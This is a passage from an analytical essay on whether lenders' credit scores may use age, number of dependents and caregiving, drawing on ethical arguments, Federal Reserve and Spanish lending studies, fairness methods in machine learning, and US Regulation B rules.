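Here k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how reliable the person's own record is. Suppose a 24-year-old has a 98% chance of repaying based on their record alone, while 92% of borrowers that age repay. With a one-year record and a k of 0.25, the estimate is 93.5%. With a ten-year record and a k of 0.75, it would be 96.5%. The group average therefore matters most for people with short records, many of whom are young.

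The industry's best reply is that every score is based on generalising from other people. A missed payment lowers an applicant's score only because earlier borrowers who missed payments later defaulted. Martin's own proposal also relied on generalising. He wanted lenders to judge a man in his seventies by his income, assets, employment record and residence, as they would a man in his twenties, but lenders can predict repayment from those facts only because they know how other borrowers repaid. Loan officers generalise too, usually without recording how they do it.

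This reply defeats the objection in its general form, since nobody can predict whether a stranger will repay without drawing on experience with other borrowers. But some facts are still more suitable than others. A payment record at least describes something the applicant did, and deducting points for a missed bill gives people a reason to pay the next one, whereas applicants cannot change their age to improve a low score.

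### Traits nobody chooses

Gosseries observes that we don't choose where ageing starts or how fast it goes. Many lay participants in Glasgow similarly objected to judging people by inherent traits.

Lenders can answer that they already rely on many facts that borrowers don't control. A factory closure cuts incomes, an illness leads to missed payments, and the length of a credit history depends partly on date of birth. A lender that ignored every such fact would have very little left to score. A borrower's lack of choice is therefore not enough reason to exclude a fact, though it may still count against using one that adds little accuracy.

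The objection that people cannot choose their age is also weaker when they can choose their timing. Gosseries points out that we can often choose the age at which we do something. An insurer that charges drivers under 25 more gives them a reason to wait, but the charge is harder to defend in a place where nobody can get about without a car. Similarly, a 22-year-old can put off borrowing for a holiday more easily than borrowing for a car to get to work.

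Whether borrowers chose their circumstances is an awkward test to apply to dependents. Many people choose to have children, but people also end up supporting someone because a parent develops dementia or a partner dies. To apply the test, a lender would have to ask how each applicant came to be supporting someone, which would be intrusive and would not help predict repayment.

### Care work and compounding injustice

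Taking points off for having children or being a carer would penalise people for work that benefits others. Women do most of this work, and many of them already earn less as a result. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has made an argument about past injustice in general that fits this case.

*Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) starts from a 1969 ruling, *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*. In that case, a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that in effect kept African-American workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. A seniority rule can do this without mentioning race. If a company once reserved certain jobs for white workers, its black workers will have fewer years in them, and a rule that rewards those years continues the old disadvantage.

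Hellman's later draft, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), distinguishes three ways in which past injustice might bind people today. They might have a duty to build fairer institutions, a duty to compensate the victims, or limits on how they may deal with those victims. Those limits could apply even to a lender that had no part in the original wrong. Hellman also separates data that injustice has made inaccurate from accurate data about differences that injustice produced. Better measurement helps only with the inaccurate data.

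Suppose a daughter goes part-time to look after her father because her brothers assume that she will. She saves less, and the lender's records correctly show that people in her position default more often. If the lender refuses her a loan because she is a carer, it imposes a further loss on her because of a role she was unfairly given.

The argument applies only if the family divided the work unjustly, so it would not cover a couple who freely agreed that one of them would stay at home. It would also count against using the daughter's low income, which has the same origin as her caring, yet no sensible lender could ignore income. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, Hellman thinks that the reasons for compounding an injustice sometimes outweigh the reasons against, but that recognising the problem should prompt a search for predictors that past injustice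 has not affected.

The strongest argument for the lender is that ignoring carers' real costs can leave them with debts they cannot pay. In the invented example, Dana would have been $50 short every month. Approving her loan out of respect for parenthood would have harmed both her and her children.

That reply justifies counting the cost of children in an affordability test, but it gives much weaker support for a further deduction from the credit score. Hellman's objection is strongest against that deduction, even if carers do default more often than other borrowers with the same money left over. The deduction protects the lender against a statistical risk, and the lender can no longer say that it protects the borrower from a bill she cannot meet.

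A lender might add that rewarding care is the state's job. Fair's proposal suggests how a legislature could reward care through credit by setting a higher acceptance rate for carers and openly accepting the extra defaults. Paying carers more would help them without adding to their debts.

### Whether unequal treatment by age evens out

Everyone who lives long enough passes through each age. Gosseries connects this with the view that justice mainly concerns how people fare over their complete lives. If a lender has always given people of 24 twenty fewer points than people of 45, Ruth bore the disadvantage two decades ago and Dana will grow out of it. The lender might therefore treat them equally over their lives, even though it treats them unequally today. A lender that deducted points from women would have no such defence. *Age, Time, and Discrimination* even argues that equality cannot explain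 what is wrong with age discrimination in many cases, because people who are disadvantaged at one age are favoured at another.

The disadvantage of youth evens out over a lifetime only under conditions that often fail. If the lender began scoring age this year, Ruth never faced that disadvantage when she was young. If house prices double while Dana is waiting, the same delay costs her more than it cost Ruth. People who die at 50 bear the whole disadvantage of youth but get only part of the later benefit. Gosseries warns that, for reasons like these, age rules often leave successive generations with unequal totals.

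He also doubts that equal lifetime totals are enough. He imagines a society in which women hold all political power and men all paid jobs one year, and they swap the next. Nobody loses over a lifetime, yet this still seems wrong, partly because it restricts people by gender for no good purpose. On Philosophy Talk's *Should All Ages Be Equal?*, with the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure as guest, Josh Landy argues more simply that refusing to hire anyone aged 50 would be unfair even though it would treat all 50-year-olds alike. *Is age discrimination a less serious form of discrimination?* rejects the idea that age discrimination is less serious on its face than discrimination by race or sex.

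Gosseries cites Bidadanure's work for another qualification, that people should have enough at every point in their lives and not merely on average. On this view, being comfortable in middle age does not make up for going without at 22, and age rules need closer scrutiny when they affect basic needs such as housing.

A lender might refuse a 22-year-old a first loan because of her age. If she wanted the loan for a holiday, she can go later, and the whole-life argument works well. If she needed it to buy a car so she could accept a job, she loses the wages and perhaps the career that would have followed, and she starts building a credit record later. Her better score at 45 may not make up for these losses, so an early refusal can reduce her total benefit over her life as well as shift some of it to later years.

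Gosseries (2023), in *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*, names two of the best justifications for age criteria: age indicates abilities, and it indicates how many opportunities a person has already had. By the second, a 78-year-old who wants a last loan to mend his roof has a weaker claim than a younger applicant, since he has probably had fifty years in which to borrow. But if he is refused, he cannot wait for an age at which the lender will treat him better. He also may not have had those opportunities. Martin told Congress about people who had paid cash all their lives and first asked for credit after 65. If they are refused then, they never get any. Gosseries calls long life an imperfect guide to past opportunities.

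The two justifications conflict here. Older borrowers tend to repay more reliably, so predicted repayment favours the man of 78, while concern for whole lives favours the woman of 22. A lender that deducts points for youth can still use the whole-life argument, but only to say that the disadvantage is temporary, which is a fair defence of a modest deduction when the loan can wait.

Caregiving can't be defended as an input the way age can, because it doesn't even out over people's lifetimes. Some people care for a disabled child for forty years, while others never care for anyone. A man who leaves his parents' care to his sister does not later take on the lower score she received for providing it. The number of dependents is a little more like age, because many people support children for a time, but some have none and some have five. Because women do more of the caring, a deduction for it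 would lower their scores repeatedly over a lifetime, much as a deduction for being female would.

### Who pays when a risk is hidden

The economic case for using group information is that somebody bears the cost when a lender ignores it. Take two equally large groups of borrowers who each want $1,000 for a year. In one group 2% default and in the other 10%, and a defaulter repays nothing. The lender pays 3% for its money. To break even at interest rate r, it needs

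(1 − share who default) × (1 + r) = 1.03

If the lender can tell the groups apart, it charges the safer one 5.1% and the riskier one 14.4%. If it cannot, it charges everyone 9.6%, based on the average default rate of 6%. The result is a cross-subsidy in which each safer borrower pays about $45 more on a $1,000 loan and each riskier borrower pays about $49 less.

So far the example has only transferred money. A larger problem arises if safer borrowers leave. Suppose safer borrowers will pay no more than 10% interest and riskier borrowers no more than 14%. At 10% both groups borrow, and the lender earns 3.4% before paying for its funds. At 11% only the riskier group borrows, and the lender loses 0.1%. Even at 14% it would earn only 2.6%. So it keeps the rate at 10%, and if more people apply than it has money for, it turns some away, including safe ones. *Introduction and Historical Development*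 sets out the general form of this argument and presents scoring as the remedy, because the lender can base its offer on a signal of risk.

If the safer borrowers would accept no more than 9%, neither group would get a loan. A shared rate of 9% would not cover the lender's costs, and the riskier group alone would need to pay 14.4%, which is more than it will accept. Lending to the safer group alone would have been profitable at 5.1%.

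The subsidy argument supports using age or dependents only if they help predict default beyond what income, debts and payment history already show. It applies equally to any trait that predicts default, including race, so it can show the harm a ban would do but not whether the ban is justified. Using age also removes only the subsidy between age groups. Careful 24-year-olds with short records would still subsidize careless ones, and they would pay more than before because the lender would no longer average their risk with that of older borrowers.

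## What happens when age or family data are left out: tests on lenders' data

Researchers can use loan records to test whether a trait helps predict default beyond what income, debts and payment history predict. They build one score with the trait and one without it, then compare their accuracy and who gains or loses. The clearest tests of this kind are on sex. For age, the best evidence comes from tests on facts that may stand in for it, such as the length of a credit history. The evidence on dependents comes mainly from one Spanish lender, and the data include very little about caregiving.

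### How credit history takes over from age

Suppose that how safe a borrower is depends on two things, the length of the borrower's credit history, H, and the borrower's age, A. In score points,

S = a + bH + cA

Here b is the number of points for one more year of history among people of the same age, and c is the number for one more year of age among people with the same history. Older people usually have longer histories, so on average

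A = d + eH

where e is how many years of age go with each extra year of history. A lender that cannot use age has to fit its score to H alone. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

S = (a + cd) + (b + ce)H

The weight on history is now b + c·e instead of b. The added c·e is an effect of age that appears in the weight on history because age and history tend to rise together. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. This bias is zero if age has no effect of its own (c = 0) or if history is unrelated to age (e = 0).

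For example, let a = 0, b = 2, c = 0.5, d = 28 and e = 0.8. Without age, each year of history adds 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 points, and everyone starts with 14 points.

| Borrower | Points with age in the model | Points without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24, 2 years of history | 16.0 | 18.8 | +2.8 |
| Aged 50, new to the country, 2 years of history | 29.0 | 18.8 | −10.2 |
| Aged 60, 30 years of history | 90.0 | 86.0 | −4.0 |

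Leaving out age narrows the gap between the 24-year-old and the 60-year-old only from 74 points to 67.2. Age directly accounted for 18 of the 74 points, but the heavier weight on history adds back 11.2. The 50-year-old loses the most because this borrower has only two years of history and is now scored like others with two years, who are about 30 on average.

To avoid this, a lender has to collect its customers' ages. It fits the model with age included and then gives everyone the same age when it calculates scores, which keeps the weight on history at 2 and stops the score from depending on age. Hurlin and colleagues attribute this method to a 2011 paper by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor.

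The formula is exact for linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression. In a model made of decision trees, the effect of age can spread across many variables.

### The Federal Reserve's study for Congress

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether credit scores harm groups protected by law. The Federal Reserve Board's resulting *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) remains unusual because it matched credit files to reliable personal data. US lenders generally may not collect details such as race outside mortgage lending, and the only such detail a credit file may contain is a date of birth.

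The credit bureau TransUnion supplied a random sample of 301,536 anonymous files from June 2003 and updated them in December 2004. The Social Security Administration added data on age, sex and race. Most of the analysis covers the 232,467 people who had two commercial scores.

Commercial credit-scoring models are secret, so the Federal Reserve Board built its own. The Board used a mechanical procedure to select, from 312 facts in the credit files, the 19 that best predicted serious trouble, such as falling 90 days behind on any account within 18 months. It fitted separate scorecards for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious past problems. None of them used age as an input. The scores rank people on a scale up to 100, with a median of 50.

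Young people rank far lower on such scores. On TransUnion's own score, converted to the same scale, people under 30 averaged 34.3 and people aged 62 or over averaged 68.1. Sex, marital status and neighbourhood explained only a small part of this gap.

To find out whether the model was using other facts as proxies for age, the Federal Reserve Board kept the same 19 facts and estimated their weights again in two "age-neutral" ways:

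- It used only people aged 40 or over, with a separate adjustment for nearly every year of age.
- It used everyone, again with an adjustment for age, and then left the adjustments out when it calculated scores. This is essentially the method described above.

The average age of a person's accounts received more weight in these models than in the ordinary model. If length of history had been weighted as it was because it stood in for age, its weight would probably have fallen and young people's scores would have risen. With the second method, the mean score of people under 30 fell by 0.4 points and that of people aged 62 or over rose by 1.5, so the ordinary model had slightly favoured the young and penalised the old. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as that of the age-neutral models.

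Three of the Board's economists later explained the surprise in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2012). They noted that account age separates good payers from bad ones better among people of the same age than across ages. For people with clean records, they compared the account age most typical of under-30s with the one most typical of over-62s. The difference was worth 0.72 on the log-odds scale in the ordinary model and about 0.97 in the age-neutral ones. In the formula, b is therefore about 0.97 and b + c·e is 0.72, so c·e is about −0.25.

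The product c·e would be negative if older borrowers did slightly worse than younger ones with the same record. The actual pattern was less regular. Even after the adjustment for age, people aged 19 to 22 did worse than their scores predicted, while those aged 23 to 29 did better. A single value of c can't describe this pattern, so a lender that gave a fixed number of points for each year of age would misjudge some of its youngest customers.

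### What it would cost to drop length of history

The Federal Reserve Board also tested leaving out the age of a person's accounts, which critics of that input usually want lenders to do. Among people with clean records, dropping average account age raised the mean score of under-30s by 5.4 points and closed about a quarter of the gap between them and people aged 62 or over.

Those 5.4 points are much larger than the 0.4 points from the proxy effect, and they come instead from discarding a fact that predicts default even among people of the same age. A legislature might still choose to help young borrowers this way, but it would not be correcting a hidden penalty for youth. The Board calls the step "counterproductive" as a way to correct the proxy effect, because account age already had too little weight.

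The Board used the KS statistic to measure the loss of predictive power. This statistic is the largest gap, at any score, between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of repayers with that score or a lower one. Removing variables based on the length of credit history from all three scorecards lowered it from 73.0 to 72.8.

The Board describes the loss of accuracy as significant, even though the KS statistic barely changed. On the clean-record scorecard, 46% of people's scores moved by at least a point in the wrong direction (up for defaulters or down for repayers), and 30% moved in the right direction. The KS statistic can miss these shifts because it measures the gap between defaulters and repayers only at the score where they are furthest apart. A lender with a cut-off at a different score might notice the change more.

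Dropping account age helped recent immigrants even more than the young, raising their mean score on that scorecard by 6.7 points. Like the 50-year-old in the example, they have short US credit histories for a reason other than youth, and they repay more like other people their age. The Federal Reserve Board suggested gathering immigrants' credit records from their home countries and, more generally, adding rent and utility payments to credit files. Either step would supply the missing information without removing account age for everyone else.

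Even a score that ignored length of history would rank young people lower. Within the three scorecards, differences between under-30s and over-62s came to 22.1 points, and payment history accounted for 10.9 of them. (One of the facts in that category, the time since a person's last missed payment, is itself partly a matter of how long the person has had credit.)

Avery and colleagues also repeated the selection of variables under age-neutral conditions, in case age had affected the original selection. Scores moved in the same direction as before, by similar amounts. The researchers would have preferred score builders to estimate weights in an age-neutral way, but thought this impractical because builders seldom have the necessary personal data. They also judged the effect too small to justify a ban on using account age. The practical objection is stronger for race than for age, because many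 credit files contain a date of birth.

The Federal Reserve Board's study had no individual data on income, wealth or employment. A separate household survey showed that young families had less income and were more likely to have been unemployed recently, so some of the apparent effect of age may be due to these differences. The study also measured the model's accuracy on the same people used to build it, over 18 months when the economy was doing fairly well. It covered only scores based on credit files, whereas lenders that use age directly mostly do so in scores built from application forms.

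### Young parents and small loans in Spain

Family circumstances are easier to study with a lender's own records. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 129,457 people who borrowed up to €700 from a Spanish online lender between 2013 and 2019. The records include age, sex, marital status, number of children and whether the borrower was a single parent. About 35% of the borrowers defaulted, far more than an ordinary bank would accept.

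The team trained a model made of many decision trees on application details, credit bureau data, bank transactions and the type of device each person used. The team left the five personal traits out of the model and used them only to compare results afterwards. The model's AUC was 0.733.

For the comparison it relied mainly on the average odds difference:

gap = ½ × [(share of repayers approved in group A − share in group B) + (share of defaulters approved in group A − share in group B)]

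A gap of −0.10 means that, among people who went on to behave the same way, the model would approve group A about ten percentage points less often on average. Kim and colleagues treated anything between −0.10 and 0.10 as fair. One trait at a time, every result passed. The picture changed once they combined traits:

| Comparison | Among | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 against 25 and over | Everyone | +0.006 |
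| | People without children | +0.023 |
| | People with one or two children | −0.121 |
| | Married people | −0.151 |
| One or two children against none | Everyone | −0.004 |
| | People under 25 | −0.140 |
| | People aged 25 and over | +0.005 |
| | Married people | +0.076 |
| Single parents against others | Everyone | −0.026 |
| | People under 25 | −0.121 |
| | People aged 25 and over | −0.061 |

A lender that checked only age would have found nothing wrong, because young people without children did slightly better than older ones and outnumbered the young parents, who did much worse. A lender that checked only whether people had children would also have missed the problem, since most parents were over 25. Dana, the 24-year-old with two children in the invented example, is one of the young parents both lenders would have missed.

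The model was responding to a real difference in repayment. Only 52% of borrowers under 25 with one or two children repaid, as did 52% of young single parents, compared with 65% of all borrowers. Any reasonably accurate model would give these groups lower scores. This disadvantages the half who would have repaid, because the model could not identify them well enough to approve them as often as other good payers. The size of the gap cannot settle whether that is unfair, which depends on the argument about group statistics.

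Leaving the traits out did not remove family size from the data either, because the lender's records include income per person and loan amount per person. A model given both total income and income per person can recover household size by dividing one by the other. The published list of inputs suggests that Kim and colleagues started with both, though it does not show how much the final model relied on them.

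More detailed data seems to have helped young borrowers as a group. When the model used only application and credit bureau data, the approval rate for under-25s was 2.8 points below that of older borrowers. With all the data, it was 0.9 points above. Adding bank transactions to the application and bureau data was enough to remove the disadvantage. This fits the idea that lenders can often measure directly what they would otherwise infer from age, although seeing everything in someone's bank account has its own drawbacks. The gap for borrowers with three or more children hardly changed.

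The gaps for single parents are hard to reconcile. The gap is −0.026 overall, but −0.063 among women and −0.074 among men. The overall figure should be close to the other two because the model treated women and men almost alike. Kim and colleagues may have defined the combined comparisons differently, so the exact sizes are less reliable than the general pattern. The gaps for young parents are consistent with the totals.

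The study also could not show what would happen if the lender used the traits, because nobody trained a second model that included the number of children. It is therefore unknown whether young parents who repay would have gained or lost.

### Experiments that remove sex

Hurlin and colleagues compared models with and without one protected trait, the applicant's sex. They used the same German data as the Glasgow studies. Its faults include doubtful coding of sex. In that data, 35% of the women and 28% of the men are labeled bad credit risks.

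Researchers trained six types of model twice, once with sex as an input and once without, and tested whether the models treated women and men more differently than chance would explain. Most models failed the test with sex as an input and passed without it. Removing sex changed each performance measure by at most six percentage points.

A neural network still failed the test with sex removed from its inputs, so other inputs must have been standing in for it. A second version of a decision tree also failed, although the first had passed. The two versions differed only in the settings that control how far the tree can branch, and a bank could reasonably have chosen either. A lender that removes a trait therefore has to test the model it uses, since a similar model may give a different result.

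To find which facts made a model fail the test, Hurlin and colleagues gave every applicant the same value for one fact at a time and reran the test on the otherwise unchanged model. If the model passed, that fact was a candidate cause. They found six for the decision tree that failed: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, bank account status and whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

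The researchers then compared two remedies. Removing credit history, purpose or savings and retraining the tree did not make approval rates pass the test, because the new tree used other facts that served the same purpose. Removing account status reduced the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673. Recording every applicant as having no telephone, without retraining, made approval rates pass and lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.833. Participants in Glasgow had singled out the telephone as irrelevant.

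These repairs may not work on new applicants, because the team trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 borrowers and tried several facts and values until some passed. The team repeated the test on Taiwanese credit card data, with separate training and test groups. Most models passed from the start, and the team could repair one that failed by holding the previous payment amount constant, which lowered the AUC from 0.770 to 0.767.

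These results may not hold for age. Credit files contain little information about sex, and the Federal Reserve Board found little evidence that its model used anything as a proxy for sex. But many facts in the same files are strongly related to age. Removing age from a model might therefore leave much of its influence in place, even if removing sex does not. The experiment provides no evidence about dependents or caregiving.

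Excluding a trait can also hurt the group that the exclusion was meant to protect. Suppose 95% of women and 93% of men with the same record repay, and equal numbers apply. A lender that ignores sex would estimate a 94% chance of repayment for all of them, which is too low for the women. Women repaid slightly more often than men in the Spanish data but defaulted more often in the German data, so whether the exclusion hurts women depends on the lender's customers. A ban on using age would tend to hurt older people whenever they repay more reliably than a lender would predict from their records.

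### Using age to correct a model

Some researchers use age to correct a model and narrow the gap between groups, rather than deleting the age field. Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann compared many such methods in 2022 on seven sets of credit data, with people under 25 as the group to protect. According to Hurlin and colleagues, the comparison showed that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable extent and still keep fairly high profits.

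Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, offer a recent method for narrowing such gaps and test it on eight public datasets. It works with any trait that splits borrowers into two groups, so a lender could apply it to people under 25 and everyone else. Their model adds a neural network to an ordinary logistic regression and confines the network to patterns that the regression cannot express. During training it minimises

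prediction error + λ × distance between the groups' scores

The distance is roughly how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match the other group's. With λ at zero, the model is trained only to predict accurately. Raising λ brings the two groups' score distributions closer together but reduces accuracy somewhat. The model performed much like logistic regression where the patterns in the data were simple, and recovered much of a neural network's advantage over logistic regression where they were more complex.

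A lender needs its past borrowers' ages to calculate that distance between age groups. A ban on collecting age would therefore prevent this correction as well as the direct use of age in scoring.

The lender also has to decide which gap between age groups to close. It might want a score of 20% to mean a 20% chance of default for both young and old, and to approve the same proportion of good payers in each group. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that a model generally cannot meet both requirements if default rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A penalty that improves young people's scores to match those of older people may leave the same score corresponding to different default risks in the two groups.

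Machine learning does not generally seem to make such gaps worse. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) credits Bono, Croxson and Giles with the first UK study, in 2021, of how accurate and fair different scoring technologies are. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reviews work on a large UK dataset in which machine-learning models predicted better without systematically treating protected groups less fairly. It concludes that gaps may come from the credit data and how risk prediction works, and not necessarily from complicated models. A lender could therefore not expect to remove the gaps by going back to a simple scorecard.

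### How much accuracy age and dependents add

The most useful figure for a lender would be the rise in AUC from adding age or dependents to a model that already contains every other input. Neither the Federal Reserve's study nor the Spanish one measured this, but both give a rough idea of its size.

The Spanish repayment figures are detailed enough to calculate how well each trait predicts on its own. For a trait with two values,

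AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of repayers with the safer value − share of defaulters with it)

Of the borrowers who repaid, 87.4% were 25 or over, compared with 86.8% of those who defaulted. This age split alone therefore has an AUC of 0.503, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The same kind of calculation gives 0.504 for number of children, in the three bands that Kim and colleagues used, and 0.515 for single parenthood. Their full model, which used none of these traits, reached 0.733.

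These figures probably understate how much age can predict. A split at 25 puts people of 30 and 60 in the same group, and very small loans attract an unusual group of borrowers. The records also cover only people the lender accepted, which may make young applicants look safer than they are. A trait that predicts little alone may matter in combination with another, as age and children did here. A scorecard that gave separate points for each would largely miss the young parents, but a tree model with both facts could pick them out precisely.

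In the US data, people under 30 did worse than others with the same score, but the Federal Reserve Board put the difference at only 0.4 percentage points. Suppose people with a certain score have an 8% chance of default, and those under 30 have an 8.4% chance. On the scale used for Ruth and Dana, that difference is worth about one and a half points. Dana lost 20 points for her age in that invented example. A lender with good credit files would need much stronger evidence from its own loans to justify deducting that much. Age might be more useful to a lender that knows little about its applicants, which is often the case with young people.

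The closest measure of caregiving is single parenthood, which was the best predictor of the three in Spain. Of the single parents, 59% repaid, compared with 65% of other borrowers. But a single parent usually has one income as well as sole care of a child, and their effects can't be separated in these figures. The figures also leave out everyone who looks after a parent or a disabled partner.

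## How US credit law treats age and its proxies

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the US federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. They forbid a loan officer to refuse someone for being 24 or 70. They do allow a statistical model to lower an applicant's score for being 24, but not for being 70. For nearly fifty years they also restricted the use of facts that correlate with age, such as the length of a credit history, but the federal regulator withdrew most of that restriction in July 2026.

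### The compromise of 1976

The original Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect in October 1975 and banned discrimination based only on sex or marital status. Amendments signed in March 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The ban on age discrimination protects only people who can make a binding contract, so a lender may still turn away a child.

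After the 1975 hearings, Congress adopted the general ban on age discrimination in credit that associations of retired people had sought, but gave lenders an exception for scoring systems that use age. To qualify, a system must be "demonstrably and statistically sound" and must not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. Congress made no such exception for race or sex. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that the age exception permits what would otherwise be disparate treatment.

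The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first version of Regulation B, had to decide whether lenders could ask for an applicant's age. The Act lets lenders ask in order to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", which might imply that they may not ask for any other reason. The Board saw serious practical problems with that reading. Its proposal, reprinted in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976), let lenders ask every applicant's age but restricted how they could use it. The Board believed Congress had meant to stop lenders from "arbitrarily cutting off credit" because of age. The proposal also barred lenders from closing an account because a customer had reached a certain age or retired, as the Chicago bank in the hearings had done to customers at 63.

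### What makes a scoring system sound

Regulation B now allows age as a predictive variable only in an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. Section 1002.2(p) sets four conditions for such a system:

1. It rests on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, or samples of them, who applied within a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts and operating costs.
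3. Its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it loses predictive ability.

A lender may buy a scoring system or build one from another lender's loans, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them. If the system fails, it no longer counts as sound for that lender, and the lender must stop scoring age.

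Most professionally built scorecards would meet these conditions, and a machine-learning model could too. A scorecard would fail them if it deducted ten points from applicants under 25 on a manager's hunch, or if it dated from 1995 and nobody had rechecked it.

The conditions apply to the system as a whole. None requires the lender to build a second model without age and compare the two, so a lender can satisfy them without knowing how much age contributes. The Board's slightly more specific 1976 proposal would have required the questions and their scores to be appropriately linked to creditworthiness under accepted standards of analysis.

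### Points for applicants aged 62 and over

Regulation B treats people as elderly from the age of 62. If a lender gives points for age, these applicants must receive at least as many as the most favoured younger group. Suppose a lender's loan records suggest the points in the middle column:

| Age | Points the data suggest | Points the lender may give |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 12 | 12 |
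| 45 to 61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 14 | 20 or more |

The lender has to raise the oldest group from 14 points to at least 20, to match the highest-scoring younger group. It could have given the oldest group 26 if the data had supported that score. The highest-scoring younger group need not be the next one down in age. If people aged 30 to 44 had 20 points and those aged 45 to 61 had 12, applicants would gain at least eight points on their 62nd birthday.

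On the scale used for Ruth and Dana, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, the six extra points overstate an older applicant's odds by 23%. An older applicant who scores 600 would appear to have odds of 50 to 1, a 2.0% chance of default, when the real odds are about 41 to 1, a 2.4% chance. The lender absorbs that cost or spreads it over its other customers, unless its older customers are already its best payers, in which case it loses nothing.

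Applicants under 30 have no such minimum. They get 15 fewer points for age than people aged 45 to 61, so their odds based on everything else must be about 1.7 times as good to reach the same total.

A model made of many decision trees does not give age a fixed number of points, and the official commentary has no procedure for checking such a model. The commentary does require lenders to treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones, which should cover any kind of model. A lender could check this by changing each older applicant's recorded age to every younger age in turn and confirming that the score never rises. This is a one-directional version of the test that the Glasgow researchers used for counterfactual fairness.

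Lenders may also go beyond the floor. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, any system may favour applicants of 62 or over, and a lender may reserve reverse mortgages for them. (A reverse mortgage pays money out to a homeowner, who usually repays nothing until they move or die.)

### Age-split scorecards

Some lenders sort applicants by age and then score each group with its own scorecard. The statistical justification is that the same fact can mean different things at different ages. Two years in a job, for example, is a long time for a 22-year-old but not for a 50-year-old.

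Regulation B distinguishes between two ways of using separate scorecards for different age groups. If a lender has one card for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else, the regulation treats the system as not scoring age, because the second card covers a wide age range that includes the elderly. If the lender has a separate card for a narrower range of older people, such as those over 60, the system does score age, and the lender must ensure that it does not assign a negative value to the age of elderly applicants as a class. The lender could check this by scoring its older applicants on both cards and comparing the averages.

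If two years in a job were worth 15 points on the young card and 5 on the general one, a woman with two years in her job would lose ten points just by turning 30. Saying that this system does not score age is a stretch. The classification makes sense only as a safeguard for the elderly, because a lender that scores them on the same card as people of 35 cannot single out their age.

The broad card also has a disadvantage for older applicants. A 70-year-old who has just moved to a smaller home may lose points for having lived there only briefly, because most of the recent movers covered by that card are younger.

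### When a person decides

Regulation B is stricter when a loan officer makes the decision or a lender uses any other method that does not qualify as a sound scoring system. In these cases, the lender may not refuse credit or set its terms because of age or information that relates exclusively to age. The lender may consider age only where it bears on some other fact about the applicant, and must do so case by case.

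In one of the commentary's examples, a loan officer may consider how long an applicant has until retirement, to judge whether the income will last as long as the loan. In another, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down because selling the home might not cover the debt and the applicant would probably die before the loan term ended. The same applicant might qualify with a larger down payment or a shorter term. The commentary also shows how age can count in an applicant's favour by explaining a short job or address history. A young person with six months in a job may have only just started work, and an older person with a new address may have moved on retirement.

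When a lender combines a credit score with an officer's review, the score may include age directly, but the officer may not count age directly. A model could therefore take 20 points off a 24-year-old applicant's score because of her age, while an officer who had read the same loan records could not refuse her for that reason.

The best argument for treating models and loan officers differently is that a regulator can check a model's use of age against repayment records but can't check an officer's impression of young people. The difference also fits what Congress heard in 1975, when the worst complaints were about blanket refusals. However, Flemming wanted applicants to be treated individually, and the Act requires this only of loan officers, which does little for someone whose application is evaluated only by a computer.

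### Why the rule leaves young adults exposed

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a 24-year-old from age discrimination, but its exception for credit scoring removes most of that protection. Several arguments support protecting young applicants less than older ones. Nearly all the evidence on age in the hearings concerned older people. Young applicants can often wait for their scores to improve, which a 78-year-old cannot do. A statistically sound system also limits the harm, because the weight given to age comes from fitting the model to data. The Federal Reserve Board's results suggest that a lender with good credit files could justify deducting only a point or two from applicants under 30.

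Allowing lenders to use age may help some young adults. The Board's model scored people aged 23 to 29 too low, and a lender barred from using age could not correct that error directly.

A lender may not deduct points for age from applicants aged 62 or over, even if it proves that its customers over 70 default more often. If a group average is a poor reason to mark down a 70-year-old, using one to mark down a 24-year-old needs a justification. That young people can wait until they are older is not an adequate one when they need a loan urgently.

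The law also makes it easier for a lender to penalise young people for their age than to favour them. A lender that wants to offer better terms to people under 62 because of their age has to set up a special purpose credit programme, which the Act exempts from its ban on discrimination. In 1976 the Board gave "young persons without previous credit experience" as an example of a group such a programme might serve.

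Since July 2026, special purpose credit programmes have been harder for profit-making lenders to run. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers and opposes the change, sets out the new conditions in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. These lenders may no longer base a programme on race, colour, national origin or sex. They may still base one on age, but they need evidence that each participant would otherwise go without credit because of their age. A lender that does not score age could hardly show this for a 22-year-old, since the immediate cause of the refusal would be a short credit history.

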